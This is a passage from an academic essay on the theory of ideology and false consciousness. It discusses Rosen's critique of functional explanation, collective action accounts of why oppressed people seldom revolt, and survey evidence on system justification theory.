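On this picture, our concepts are like spectacles that distort everything we see and that we can't examine. Rosen calls this a philosophical myth. He accepts that interests can distort people's judgement, but denies that they do it in this wholesale and hidden way. One reason to agree with him is that if we couldn't examine the spectacles, nobody could have discovered that they distort anything. People can also examine the concepts they grew up with. The mill owner who expects a shorter working day to ruin the town can visit a town that has adopted one, and he may even notice that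 he was using "ruin" to mean lower profits.

If Rosen is right, a critic doesn't need a privileged standpoint, but she has no guarantee of being objective. He accepts that it is bold for a theorist of ideology to claim to know better than other people what they ought to think or feel about something. But he points out that people constantly make the same claim about themselves. The eldest daughter now thinks she was wrong at fifteen to feel guilty whenever she disagreed with her father. If she can be right about that, someone else could have been right about it at the time. Rosen adds that anyone who makes such a judgement has to justify it, particularly if it is about somebody else.

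The comparison shows that such judgements can be correct, but it doesn't show which ones are. A woman who has joined a cult will also say that she used to be blind. And the eldest can remember how things seemed to the younger self she is correcting, whereas a critic has to find out how they seem to somebody else. But the critic asks to be trusted only as far as her reasons justify, so the people she criticises can accept one of her judgements and reject another.

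### Condescension

Critics of ideology have often assumed too quickly that oppressed people believe what their oppressors tell them. For a whole group to accept false beliefs that harmed its own interests, its members would all have to reason badly in the same direction for a long time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this the "Not-Very-Bright Thesis".

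In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Jason Stanley argues that people tend to acquire the ideology of the privileged, because they hear hardly any other and can't choose their beliefs at will. In *The Epistemology of Propaganda*, a contribution to a symposium on the book, McKinnon (2018) replies that oppressed people don't need to hear of an alternative, because their own lives supply one. For example, a trans woman knows that she isn't a sexual predator, even if campaigners portray trans women that way. McKinnon thinks the people most likely to believe such claims are well-meaning members of the dominant group, who have no experience to check them against.

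The example is persuasive, but it concerns something a person can hardly be wrong about. A packer knows just as surely that he isn't lazy, but he may not know whether his employer could afford to pay him more. McKinnon accepts that people have to struggle to gain knowledge of their oppression.

Dular and Ward, in *The Harms of the Internalized Oppression Worry*, object when philosophers observe that some women have absorbed sexist ideas about themselves and conclude that women in general can't choose freely or understand their own situation. That conclusion requires evidence about how many women have absorbed these ideas. Compliance isn't enough evidence, since a mother may leave her job because childcare is expensive and her husband earns more, without thinking that mothers belong at home. Dular and Ward also argue that the inference does harm, for instance by undermining people's trust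 in their own judgement. These harms are a reason to take care before making such a claim, but they don't show that it is false.

A critic can avoid most of this by being specific. She might say that these packers are wrong about what the firm can afford, show them the accounts, and explain why they hadn't seen them before. Her claim doesn't imply that the packers are stupid, and they can check it. That differs from saying that packers have false consciousness and that she will decide what they really want.

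Calling people's values false is much more dangerous when a party or a state does it. If a party treats every departure from its line as false consciousness, as some Marxists did, it can take a worker's objection as further evidence that he needs its guidance. Isaiah Berlin warned in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that rulers who claim to speak for people's real selves can ignore what those people actually want and coerce them in the name of their freedom.

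Buchanan and Levinson ask whether people who saw through ideology would thereby have special authority over the rest. Their insight alone would not give them that authority. A doctor may know better than her patient what smoking is doing to him, but she has no right to lock him up until he stops. A ruling party's claim to know better is also less likely to be true than a doctor's, because the party can silence anyone who finds a mistake in it. The party spreads the belief that it knows the workers' real interests, gains from that belief and protects it with its own power, and critics of ideology are supposed to be suspicious of beliefs like that.

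### When each side accuses the other

Suppose a mothers' group and a fathers' group in the same town have each met for a year. The fathers say that family courts favour mothers, and that the mothers can't see it because feminism has taught them to think of themselves as victims. The mothers say that the courts favour fathers, and that the fathers can't see it because they are used to getting their way.

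The two groups can't settle their dispute by claiming a privileged standpoint, since each will claim it for itself. They could ask one of Mannheim's intellectuals to judge between them, but the losing group would question his independence. Consciousness raising may explain how each group came to notice what it complains of, but both groups have done it, so it doesn't show which group is right.

Immanent critique is more promising, because both groups say that courts should treat mothers and fathers alike. They can then examine the particular claim, as Rosen suggests. Suppose the court's records cover 200 disputes over where a child should live, and mothers won 148 of them. The fathers think this proves their case, but the records also show who had looked after the child before the parents separated.

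| Who had done most of the care | Disputes | Mother won | Father won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 140 | 126 | 14 |
| Father | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Both equally | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Parents who had done most of the care won custody nine times in ten, whether they were mothers or fathers. When parents had shared the care equally, mothers and fathers won equally often. These figures count against both groups' claims, and neither group has to accept the other's view of society to understand them. If one group refused to look at the records, the other could fairly think that something besides evidence sustained that group's belief.

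The fathers might read the records and still object to the courts. They could say past care should count for less, because their employers expected them to work late while their wives were at home with the children. The mothers could answer that a child needs the parent who was there. The records don't show that either group is deluded about this. The two groups disagree about what is fair, and if either keeps calling the other's view false consciousness, it has to argue that the view is wrong as well as explain where it came from.

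## Does Rosen refute the theory of ideology?

Someone who calls a view false consciousness needs to explain why people hold it, and Michael Rosen thinks the usual explanation fails. He made this argument in *On Voluntary Servitude* (1996), a history and critique of the theory of ideology, and restated it in an article four years later. Herzog (1997), in *Review of On Voluntary Servitude*, summarizes Rosen as finding the theory "a spectacular mess".

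### What Rosen accepts and what he rejects

Rosen takes his definition of ideology from Adorno's phrase "necessary false consciousness", but he requires more than that a society produces the belief. On his definition, false consciousness is ideology only if it helps to sustain a social order and exists *because* it does so. This is a functional explanation, since it explains a belief by its effects.

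A belief isn't ideological just because it has something to do with politics. People once believed that comets foretold misfortune, and the belief had large political consequences, but it wasn't ideology. If scientists hold false beliefs about mad cow disease because a stingy government won't pay for research, that isn't ideology either.

Rosen denies that societies produce the false consciousness they need to survive, but he accepts that false consciousness exists. He agrees that people's values and feelings can go against their interests, and he defends the idea of false consciousness against postmodern doubts about truth. A philosopher like Richard Rorty, who denied that true statements correspond to the one true world, could still tell the difference between "Paris is south of London" and "Paris is south of Rome", and a critic of ideology needs no more than that.

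His target is therefore narrower than the theory of ideology as a whole. His argument doesn't apply to Gilabert, for example, who avoided functional explanation. But anyone who says that capitalism *gives* workers the beliefs that keep it going has to answer Rosen.

### Owls, giraffes and societies

Functional explanations are common in biology. For example, an owl eats mice because eating them helps it survive. This explanation isn't puzzling, because an owl is a single organism that keeps itself alive.

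We also say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves. Rosen points out that this is stranger, because a species is only a great many separate giraffes and can't look after itself as an owl does. The explanation works because we can tell a story about the individual animals:

1. Some giraffes happen to have longer necks than others.
2. Those with longer necks reach more leaves, so more of them live to breed.
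3. Their calves tend to inherit long necks.
4. After many generations, most giraffes have them.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history in a 1978 book, called a story like this an "elaborating explanation". It connects the good a trait does with the trait's existence. Cohen thought that functional explanations of social facts need one too, and that it has to be about individual people.

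Rosen is less strict. He would let theorists treat a society as a self-maintaining whole, like the owl, if this gave them good explanations that they couldn't get otherwise. He thinks it doesn't, because there is little sign that societies generally produce the beliefs they need. In 1789, for example, the French monarchy needed much more reverence than its subjects gave it. If a society is more like the giraffes, Marxists need an elaborating explanation, and Rosen finds nothing in their work comparable to natural selection. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be, since countries don't reproduce and there have never been thousands of capitalist societies with randomly varying beliefs, most of which died out.

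Later theorists often took the missing explanation for granted. Althusser asked how a society secures the reproduction of its relations of production, but Rosen complains that he never asked whether it does. Habermas wrote that political power "requires" a new legitimation once the old one has collapsed, and that a substitute "hence" appears. But needing something doesn't guarantee getting it, as a village in a drought may get no rain. Althusser could fairly reply that capitalism had in fact lasted, so it made sense to ask how, but its survival wouldn't show that people's beliefs had much to do with it.

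### From obedience to illusion

Without a mechanism, a theorist can try to infer that there must be one. Rosen sets out the inference in four steps:

1. Contemporary societies are capitalist, therefore exploitative, and therefore oppressive.
2. Their members accept them.
3. So their members must suffer from false consciousness.
4. This false consciousness is no accident, but a product of the societies themselves.

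He grants the first step for the sake of argument, though many people wouldn't. He calls the move to the third step highly dubious and the move to the fourth no better.

The first problem is that people can "accept" a society without thinking it rightful, like a worker who thinks her wage is outrageous but is afraid to strike. If "accept" means thinking the society rightful, we need evidence of whether people do. Those who do may have compared it with the alternatives and preferred it, perhaps reasonably.

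The last step is weak even if they are deluded. Some false beliefs come from wishful thinking or bad reasoning, which people would be prone to in any society. Others have a social cause, but that cause isn't that they help keep the society going. A newspaper might print scare stories about immigrants only because they sell. If the stories also distract its readers from their low wages, that helps their employers, but it isn't why the paper printed them.

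### Who owns the newspapers?

Marxists can fall back on the argument from *The German Ideology* that the rulers' ideas prevail because rulers control the schools and the press. Rosen finds it easy to believe that rulers form ideas that suit them, but he points out that this argument treats the two classes differently. The rulers' ideas follow from their own interests, whereas the people they rule passively take in whatever the schools and newspapers give them. If interests shape ideas, a weaver's interests ought to shape hers. Marxists still need to explain why she would accept ideas that cost her money.

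Kogelmann (2025), in *The Demand and Supply of False Consciousness*, adds that newspaper owners compete with each other. If a town's only newspaper takes the employers' side but many readers would rather hear the other side, the owner of a second paper can make money by printing it, even if he is an employer himself. Both papers can keep taking the employers' side only if readers to some extent want to read it. The argument works well where the press is free, but less well where editors are arrested for printing the other side.

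People don't passively absorb propaganda under censorship either. Kogelmann cites a study of Nazi radio by Maja Adena and colleagues. Better radio reception made people more anti-Semitic in areas with a history of anti-Semitism. In areas without one, a one-standard-deviation increase in access to radio led to 28 per cent fewer deportations of Jews and 45 per cent fewer letters to the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer*. These listeners already had views when the broadcasts began, so the study is weaker evidence about how far a school can shape the views of a six-year-old.

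### The hostages and the gunman

Rosen also offers a rival explanation of why oppressed people don't revolt. A lone gunman is holding a group of hostages. Each may know that together they could overpower him, but they have no way to coordinate, so they stay where they are. None of them thinks the gunman has a right to be in charge.

According to Finlayson's *On Mountains and Molehills* (2014), Rosen made the hostages' problem harder in his 1996 book. A revolt usually doesn't need everyone to join, so each hostage would prefer to hang back while the others rush the gunman, and if they all reason like this, nobody moves.

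Barrett (2023), in *Ideology Critique and Game Theory*, separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The table shows how two farm labourers might rank the possible results of a revolt.

| Result | A labourer who would rather leave it to others | A labourer who will join if others do |
|---|---|---|
| The others revolt and she stays at home | Best | Second |
| Everyone revolts | Second | Best |
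| Nobody revolts | Third | Third |
| She revolts alone | Worst | Worst |

The first labourer faces what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. She does better by staying at home whatever the others do, so a district full of people like her will never revolt, although every one of them would prefer a general revolt to none. The second labourer is in an assurance game, because she only needs to know that the others are coming. People like her could revolt if they had some way of reassuring each other, which is what a secret police force tries to prevent.

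Some people also obey because they profit from it. Roberts draws on Estienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century Frenchman who asked in his essay on voluntary servitude how one feeble man could tyrannise a nation. Part of his answer was patronage. The tyrant has a few favourites, who have clients of their own, and so on down to the guards, and all of them put up with him for a share of the plunder. They may despise him. Some may be making a foolish bargain, but they needn't think he has any right to rule.

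Joseph Heath takes the argument further in *Ideology, Irrationality and Collectively Self-defeating Behavior* (2000). He says theorists introduced the concept of ideology to explain why people help to maintain institutions that oppress them. Barrett reports that Heath thinks collective action problems better explain the vast majority of oppressive practices. If he is right, exposing an ideology won't do much good, just as telling two prisoners that they are in a prisoner's dilemma doesn't get either of them out of it. Heath suggests that one sign of a collective action problem is that nearly everyone already seems to agree with the critics and nothing changes.

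Sankaran points out that people follow unjust conventions because they would lose by departing from them alone. He regards ideologies as conventions too, so this applies even to people who really are in the grip of an ideology. Suppose every family in a village comes to see its rules about female chastity as unjust. A family that ignores the rules may still be unable to find husbands for its daughters, so each family goes on enforcing them. Sankaran concludes that convincing everyone isn't enough, because they also have to change together.

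### Is this what the theory was for?

Finlayson thinks Rosen has answered a question that the theory of ideology was never meant to answer. She doesn't find it mysterious that oppressed people seldom revolt, because they are busy and frightened, they don't know what their neighbours would do, and the first few to act are usually punished. Like Roberts, she doubts that Marx was trying to explain why revolts are rare, since he expected the workers to revolt quite soon.

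She also objects to Rosen's use of the hostages. Working out what perfectly rational people would do shows that a population *could* stay quiet without illusions, not that any real population does. And she doubts that perfectly rational hostages would stay quiet. If they are all alike and know it, she argues, each can be sure that the others will decide the same way, so either all of them will rush the gunman or none will, and they would choose to rush him. Many decision theorists would reject this, because one hostage's choice doesn't affect what the others choose, however alike they are.

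Finlayson's own version of the example is more lifelike. Her hostages have to form a human pyramid to reach a button on the ceiling that will electrocute the gunman. Telling any one of them to climb on another's shoulders is no use, because they need a shared plan and have to make it in front of the gunman. Real movements need organisation in much the same way, so people who have none can sensibly expect a revolt to fail.

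So Finlayson and Rosen largely agree about why revolts are rare, but they disagree about what this means for the theory of ideology. Finlayson sees the theory as a general account of how people's ideas depend on social interests, which might help to explain why British women waited so long for an equal vote, or why a colleague rejects the kind of evidence he normally finds convincing. On this view, the theory should also apply to comfortable people. She suggests asking why well-educated philosophers who think of themselves as champions of the oppressed do so little to live up to that image.

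Finlayson is right that a better explanation of obedience doesn't refute the theory. But a general account that explains ideas by the interests they serve still relies on functional explanation, the part of the theory that Rosen says lacks a mechanism. She says that Rosen's other arguments fail too, but she doesn't try to show it in this essay.

### How beliefs change the game

Barrett answers Heath and Sankaran in their own terms. What people are willing to do depends on what they think their options are and what they believe will result from them, so a critic who corrects those beliefs can change the game people are playing.

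The labourer who would rather leave the revolt to others may feel this way because the landlords have convinced everyone that they have two thousand armed men, when they have two hundred. Once she learns the real number, joining a general revolt looks less dangerous, and if she cares enough about her neighbours, she may now prefer to join as long as they do. The prisoner's dilemma has then become an assurance game, in which the labourers need only reassure each other that they will join.

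Barrett thinks something similar happened in campaigns against foot-binding and female genital cutting. Parents often had false beliefs about the effects of the practice, or thought it natural and unchangeable. Correcting these beliefs made parents want to stop, and public pledges then let many families stop at once. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, 94 per cent of the population bound their daughters' feet in 1899 and nobody did by 1919, according to figures that the political scientist Gerry Mackie cites. Sankaran uses the same history to show that persuasion wasn't enough. Both seem to be right, because families needed the pledges but wouldn't have pledged to give up something they still thought was good for their daughters.

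Sometimes no pledge is needed, because people differ in how many others they need to see go first. Suppose a mill has a hundred workers. One will strike if one other person does, another if two others do, and so on up to a worker who will strike if ninety-nine others do. None of these ninety-nine will start. If a pamphlet persuades the hundredth to walk out alone, they all follow, one after another. But if the worker who was waiting for three others waits for four instead, the strike stops at three people. A critic usually can't tell which kind of mill she is in, so Barrett claims only that criticism sometimes works.

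Beliefs can also stop people from considering revolt at all, so that they never face a collective action problem. Buchanan (2025), in *The Explanatory Power of Ideology*, points out that nobody weighs the risks of joining a revolt against something they consider natural, just, or far too strong to fight. He adds that ideologies, including those of revolutionaries, can help people act together, so he is using the word in its descriptive sense. An ideology can keep someone from asking whether he could leave the fighting to others, as with the French revolutionary soldier Georges Sorel described, who died smiling as his comrades trod over his body into a breach in the enemy's defences.

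The two explanations are therefore compatible, and the same people may be both mistaken and unable to organise. *Ideology vs. Collective Action* recommends deciding between them case by case, on the evidence. The obvious evidence is what people say when it is safe to speak. Labourers who curse the landlord as soon as he is out of earshot have the hostages' problem, while those who defend him to each other in private may really believe in him.

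### Could there be a mechanism after all?

These replies defend the claim that false beliefs help to keep bad arrangements going, but they don't show that the beliefs exist *because* they have this effect. Rosen asked for a mechanism like natural selection that would explain why the effect sustains the beliefs, and there are at least three candidates.

Smith, in *Selection for Oppression*, generalises natural selection. He distinguishes what a thing happens to do from what it is for. The igniter in a gas oven is for lighting the oven, even when it is broken. A cigarette dropped into the oven may light it too, but that isn't what cigarettes are for. Smith thinks ideological beliefs are *for* promoting oppression in the same sense that igniters are for lighting ovens, even if nobody designed the beliefs to do so.

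Smith takes the explanation from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explained how anything, living or not, can acquire a purpose without a designer. It must be a copy of earlier examples, and those must have been copied because of some effect they had. Beliefs meet the first condition, since people copy them from parents, teachers and books. Smith illustrates the second with the belief that Black people are inferior. It spread along with the Atlantic slave trade, which made many people rich, and those who gained most had great influence over publishers, lawmakers and scientists. The belief let them reconcile slavery with their principles about liberty, though most people who passed it on did not have that purpose in mind.

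This is the right kind of explanation, since it doesn't treat society as an organism. But Smith says that such beliefs spread because they "support, justify, stabilize" domination, and these aren't quite the same. Perhaps people repeated the belief because it eased slaveholders' consciences, and it would have spread just as well if it had done nothing to keep anyone enslaved. To decide, a historian might check whether writers and legislators promoted it hardest when slavery was under threat. Smith accepts that we can only tell whether a belief is ideological by studying its history, so historians can use his theory to work out what to look for, but they still have to do the research.

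The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole provide a different mechanism, which Kogelmann uses to explain why people might want to believe things that suit their rulers. About 29 per cent of Americans think that the poor are trapped in poverty, compared with 60 per cent of Europeans, though people's actual chances seem to be similar. Between 1984 and 1999, 34 per cent of Americans in the middle fifth of incomes rose into the top two fifths, and so did 31 per cent of Germans. Bénabou and Tirole's model explains the difference in beliefs with a loop:

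1. Where the state gives the poor little help, people have a strong reason to work hard.
2. It is easier to work hard if you believe that effort pays, so people look for evidence that it does and teach their children the same.
3. People who believe this see less need for welfare, and vote against it.
4. The state goes on giving the poor little help, so the belief goes on being useful.

In this model, the belief lasts partly because it sustains the arrangement that makes it worth having, which is close to what Rosen said nobody could explain. The model also works in the other direction. Where taxes and benefits are high, people find it easier to pay their taxes if they believe success depends on luck, so they vote to keep the benefits. A belief can therefore sustain itself by the same mechanism without serving the rich. And a model shows only how something could happen, so someone still has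 to find out whether Americans' optimism actually arose this way.

Philip Pettit makes a more modest suggestion, which he calls virtual selection. A value's usefulness may explain why it would survive a threat, even if it has nothing to do with how the value arose. Imagine villagers who defer to their landlord for purely religious reasons, so he has never had to encourage them. If their deference began to fade, he would pay for suitable sermons and it would recover. The deference is then hard to get rid of because it is useful to him, although its usefulness did nothing to produce it. The critic would need evidence of what the landlord would do, perhaps from a neighbouring village where deference did begin to fade.

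So Rosen has shown that a critic who offers a functional explanation of a belief needs a mechanism, and evidence that it operated in the case at hand. Observing that the belief is convenient for the people in charge isn't enough. But he hasn't shown that such explanations are impossible.

### When somebody does it on purpose

The landlord who pays for sermons wouldn't be an example of ideology in Rosen's sense. Rosen says that, according to the theory, the ruled accept their rulers because something about the structure of society produces an illusion, not because anyone has deliberately tricked them or fed them propaganda. He objects to the claim that society produces the illusion in this hidden way. He doesn't discuss what follows for values that somebody instils on purpose, but given his definition, the objection doesn't seem to apply to them.

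An oven igniter is good at lighting ovens because an engineer designed it to do that, so we don't need natural selection to explain it. The same is true of the value a father instils when he teaches his daughters to obey so that he can stay in charge. The value exists because he expected it to benefit him, and his intention links the benefit to the value's existence. We don't have to suppose that the household, let alone society, maintains itself as an organism like an owl does.

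A critic who claims that a value was instilled deliberately has other things to prove. She needs evidence that somebody meant to instil it and of what they hoped to gain, because people can also instil values for reasons other than their own gain. An adult can teach obedience to keep a child off the road, and a company can praise hard work because its directors sincerely admire it. She also has to show that the teaching worked. Rosen's question about why the ruled would accept their rulers' ideas applies again here, since commissioning a sermon does not ensure that the congregation will believe it.

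Suppose a mill owner pays for a Sunday school to teach that punctuality is a virtue, and the minutes of a board meeting record that he did so because late workers cost him money. Twenty years later, the whole valley prizes punctuality. The minutes prove what he wanted, but if people in the next valley, which never had a Sunday school, are just as punctual because they have trains to catch, his school probably had little effect.

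Even if the school did work, the plan may not explain why the value lasts. The owner could die and the mill close, and the teachers could go on praising punctuality because they believe in it. A critic can still say that the value began as a way of saving a mill owner money. To say that it survives because it serves employers today, she needs to identify either a new plan or one of the mechanisms Rosen asked for.

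## Do subordinate people hold values that work against them?

A mill owner's minutes can prove that he wanted his workers to value punctuality, but we have to study the workers to find out whether they do. Critics of ideology have often relied instead on how seldom oppressed people revolt. ISSEP's *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, a summary of a book by the psychologist John Jost, observes that slavery, caste and apartheid all had very long periods of "stability and perceived legitimacy". The length of these periods is enough to show that the systems were stable, but we need separate evidence of what slaves and subjects thought to show that they saw them as legitimate.

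The absence of revolt can't show that subordinate people hold values that work against them, since false consciousness was supposed to explain that absence. People may also not revolt because, like some hostages, they can't coordinate. Finlayson notes that hungry people who don't steal may think stealing is wrong or may not know how to do it.

What people say in private, and what they do once dissent becomes safe, tell us more.

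### What people say behind the landlord's back

In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980), the sociologists Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner used historical evidence to argue against the thesis that a ruling class stays in power largely because the classes below it accept its ideology. They argued that medieval peasants held official Christian beliefs only loosely. Landowning families took the Church's teaching on marriage and chastity more seriously, and it helped them pass an estate to one undisputed heir. On this account, a dominant ideology mainly unites the ruling class, and everyone else complies because they have to make a living, a pressure Marx called the "dull compulsion" of economic relations.

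Medieval peasants left few records of their beliefs, and much of what we have comes from clergymen who disapproved of them. The evidence about modern workers is better, but it doesn't clearly favour either side. In 1970 the sociologist Michael Mann reviewed British and American surveys and found that workers often agreed with general statements that suited their employers, but were more critical when asked about their daily lives. A fitter might agree that anyone can get ahead in Britain, but say that only the manager's friends get ahead at his own factory. Followers of Gramsci could say they expected this mixture, since Gramsci never claimed that workers accept everything their rulers believe.

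In the late 1970s, the political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice village he called Sedaka, where combine harvesters had recently taken away much of the poor villagers' work. The poor were polite to the rich farmers in person, but among themselves they called them stingy, and some pilfered rice or quietly damaged the machines. Scott concluded in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990) that historians who rely on what subordinate people say in front of their superiors will greatly overestimate consent.

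Scott distinguished a "thick" theory of false consciousness, in which subordinate people think their position is just, from a "thin" one, in which they only think it is inevitable. He rejected the thick theory and had serious doubts about the thin one, because serfs who had never seen another kind of society could still imagine one in which they and their lords changed places. But he allowed that people may sincerely accept a hierarchy if they expect to reach the top of it in time, or if those in charge isolate them and watch them constantly. A son who will inherit his father's authority may therefore really believe in obedience, as may daughters who never get a chance to talk to each other in private.

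Private complaints are good evidence that people resent how the powerful behave, but the people complaining may still accept that someone should have that power. Scott's villagers complained that the rich no longer gave the poor the work and charity they owed them, but a villager could say this and still think it natural that some people are rich.

### A quiet valley in Appalachia

John Gaventa reached a different conclusion in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky. A British-owned company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century and still owned it in the 1970s. The valley produced a lot of coal and its people were very poor, but they seldom challenged the company. Gaventa argued that they had learned not to through repeated defeat. The company and its allies controlled jobs, houses and local offices,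 so early protests failed. After enough defeats, he thought, people stop making demands and eventually stop thinking of their troubles as something anyone could put right.

Gaventa knew that the valley's quiet wasn't proof in itself, so he compared the valley at different times and with other places nearby to see whether people raised grievances when or where the company had less power. This is the right kind of test, though a study of one valley can't establish how common the pattern is.

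His framework came from the political theorist Steven Lukes. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes argued that the powerful can win open disputes and keep others from starting, but can also shape what people want, so that nobody feels a grievance. He later defended the term "false consciousness", which he took to mean the power to mislead, without implying that the critic has special access to the truth. Lukes also thought Scott had shown less than he claimed, because private dissent among some subordinate people doesn't rule out sincere acceptance among others.

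Lukes's later defence of the idea of false consciousness concerns poor working-class Americans who vote Republican. If some of them care more about abortion than about their income, a critic who calls them deluded is only disagreeing with their priorities. She has a better case against a voter who supports a tax cut because he thinks most of the money will go to people like him, when it will mostly go to the rich.

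The people of Clear Fork weren't clearly mistaken either. For decades they were right that anyone who fought the company would lose. Their resignation became false consciousness only if they still thought the company was unbeatable after it had weakened.

### Pretending, making do and being mistaken

In May 1989 the East German government announced that nearly 99 per cent of voters had backed its candidates in local elections. In the free election of March 1990, the former ruling party won 16 per cent. Officials had padded the earlier figure, but most voters had still handed in the government's list unmarked. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. People who do it also mislead each other. In a poll taken a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, only 5 per cent of East Germans said that a year earlier they had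 expected such a revolution.

Some of those voters had probably changed their minds after hearing others criticise the government, so we can't infer their 1989 views directly from the 1990 vote. Kuran also points out that pretence can turn into belief over time. If parents never voice an objection, their children may grow up without ever thinking of it.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster described a different condition, adaptive preference, in which people's wants shrink, without their noticing, to fit what they can get. The book is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides he doesn't want them. Elster didn't count deliberately giving up a hopeless ambition as an adaptive preference.

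These conditions can look the same from outside. Suppose a bank allows only men to become managers, and a woman who works there as a clerk says she doesn't want to be a manager.

| Condition | What she privately thinks | What she does when the bank opens the job to women |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference | She likes her present work and would choose it anyway | She stays where she is |
| Preference falsification | She wants the job but is afraid to say so | She applies |
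| Adaptive preference | She stopped wanting the job because she couldn't have it | She may begin to want it |
| False consciousness | She wrongly believes that women can't manage, because everyone at the bank says so | She stays where she is until she sees a woman do the job well |

The clerk who is afraid to speak knows what she wants, so she doesn't have false consciousness. The clerk who has come to want less may be correct about every fact. Her preference is false consciousness only in the sense that it may go against her interests, for reasons rooted in how her society treats women. A short man who gives up wanting to play professional basketball has also adapted his preference, but nobody need have wronged him.

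All four of the bank's clerks would give the same answer in a survey, and only a change in the rule would begin to show differences between them.

### Do the poor defend society more than the rich do?

Psychologists have surveyed far more people than any ethnographer could. In 1994 Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed system justification theory, the idea that people are motivated to see their society as fair, as well as to think well of themselves and their group. Jost (2000) complains that rival theories underestimate "the power of false consciousness" to make people endorse beliefs contrary to their own interests.

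The boldest version of the theory, the status-legitimacy hypothesis, is that disadvantaged people will sometimes defend their society *more* than advantaged people do. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, explain the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

1. People want to think well of themselves, their group and their society.
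2. A rich woman can easily do all of these at once. A poor woman who thinks her society is fair has to wonder whether she and people like her deserve to be poor.
3. The poor woman may also realise that by going along with the society she helps to keep it stable.
4. This makes her uncomfortable, and she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the society is fair after all.
5. The rich woman has no such discomfort to relieve, so the poor woman may end up defending the society more strongly.

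Jost expected this mainly in unequal countries where people believe in merit and are free to protest, because people there feel more responsible for their position. He and his colleagues found some support in American national surveys. In one, poorer respondents were more likely than others to call economic inequality legitimate and necessary.

Larger studies have mostly gone against the hypothesis. *Do the disadvantaged legitimize the social system?* (Brandt, 2013) used data from 151,794 respondents to two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey. The average effect was usually close to zero or the opposite of the predicted one. The predicted effect was no more reliable in countries with more inequality or more civil liberties.

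In the 2020 study, Brandt and colleagues asked 12,788 people in 30 countries, most of them students, to place themselves on a ten-rung ladder of social standing. They also measured how legitimate people thought the system was. People at the top of the ladder rated it more legitimate than people at the bottom did, by about 15 per cent of the scale. The researchers tested eight factors that might reverse this result, including self-esteem and inequality, but none did.

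*A cross-cultural test of competing hypotheses about system justification* (Valdes, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested preregistered predictions using answers from 24,009 people in 42 countries. Respondents rated four statements, such as "In general, I find society to be fair", from 1 to 7. People with more income or education agreed slightly more, with a coefficient of 0.06 for each. Income, education, age and gender together accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in the answers, so how well off someone is barely predicts whether they think their society is fair.

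The exceptions included Peru, Pakistan, Morocco and Kenya, where people with lower objective status justified the system more. *Across borders and time*, an undated preprint, reports "weak and inconsistent support" for Jost's hypothesis in China when researchers measured status by objective indicators. A 2021 study of 48,802 people in 28 countries had seemed to support the hypothesis where inequality was high. Owuamalam, Caricati and colleagues (2025) reanalysed its data in *Re-Examining Buchel et al.'s (2021) Test of the Status Legitimacy Hypothesis* and found that people with lower status often justified the system less, even in very unequal societies, though inequality sometimes narrowed the gap.

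These results are evidence against the bold hypothesis, but false consciousness could still be common. Suppose 70% of rich people and 40% of poor people think an unjust society is fair. The rich are more likely to believe it, but 40% of the poor still hold a belief that works against them. So we need to know what share of poor people hold such beliefs, not just how they compare with the rich.

The average answers suggest that approval of the system is far from universal. In the study by Valdes and colleagues, the average was about 3.6, a little below the neutral point of 4. However, they recruited people through an online panel, which probably missed many of the poorest, and respondents in a police state may have been cautious. The answers also partly reflect who is in office, since both left and right thought better of the system when their own side governed.

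### Is there a separate motive?

The psychologists Chuma Kevin Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears accept that disadvantaged people sometimes support the system, but doubt that a special motive is needed to explain this. They think people may support the system out of national pride, because doing so is the custom in their group, or because they expect their group to rise within it.

The two theories make different predictions about people who feel strongly attached to a disadvantaged group. If Jost is right, that attachment should make them less likely to defend the system. His critics think strongly attached members can support the system more, provided the hierarchy seems stable and legitimate.

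*The Relationship Between Social Identification and System Justification* (Caricati, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 papers covering 395,855 people. In high-status groups, those who identified more with their group supported the system somewhat more, with an effect of 0.19 (at this size, about the same as a correlation). In low-status groups the effect was almost zero (0.01). It became positive only where people's position was stable or seemed legitimate, as the critics had predicted. The team includes all three critics, but the overall result for low-status groups doesn't clearly support either side.

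Other studies more directly support explanations based on ordinary motives. *Cultural Group Norms for Harmony*, which draws on surveys of 221,297 people spanning 27 years, found that poorer and less educated Asians trusted their governments more if they had strong national pride and valued harmony. Owuamalam (2021), in *Why do women support socio‐economic systems that favour men more?*, found that women supported such systems mostly when they were hopeful about future equality.

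A woman with this hope needn't think that her present pay is fair. She has made a prediction, and a critic can show her whether the pay gap is closing. Her support may also depend on results. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers tracked 43,000 women for 14 years*, describes a New Zealand study by Sarah Buhl and colleagues. As the country's gender equality score rose, white heterosexual women with egalitarian views became less critical of the political system, while egalitarian women from ethnic and sexual minorities remained as critical as before. The changes were small and the study can't establish their cause, but they look more like a response to how the system treats people than the result of a need to defend it.

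People can also endorse a society's ideals without thinking that it lives up to them. A cleaner who says that hard work should pay, for example, may be complaining that hers doesn't. *The Meaning and Role of Ideology in System Justification and Resistance* (2013) reports that Americans of every status endorsed such ideals more to promote an ideal system than to justify the existing one. Low-status people were more likely to notice that the existing system fell short of the ideal.

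### Why someone might want to believe it

Some subordinate people sincerely accept ideas that suit their rulers. Elster asked why they would, when ideas that suit subordinate people better are usually in circulation. Kogelmann calls this the "origin puzzle" and answers that believing the rulers' ideology can be good for the people who believe it.

He distinguishes believing from pretending to believe. A tenant can please his landlord just by saying the right things, but he gets other benefits only if he believes them.

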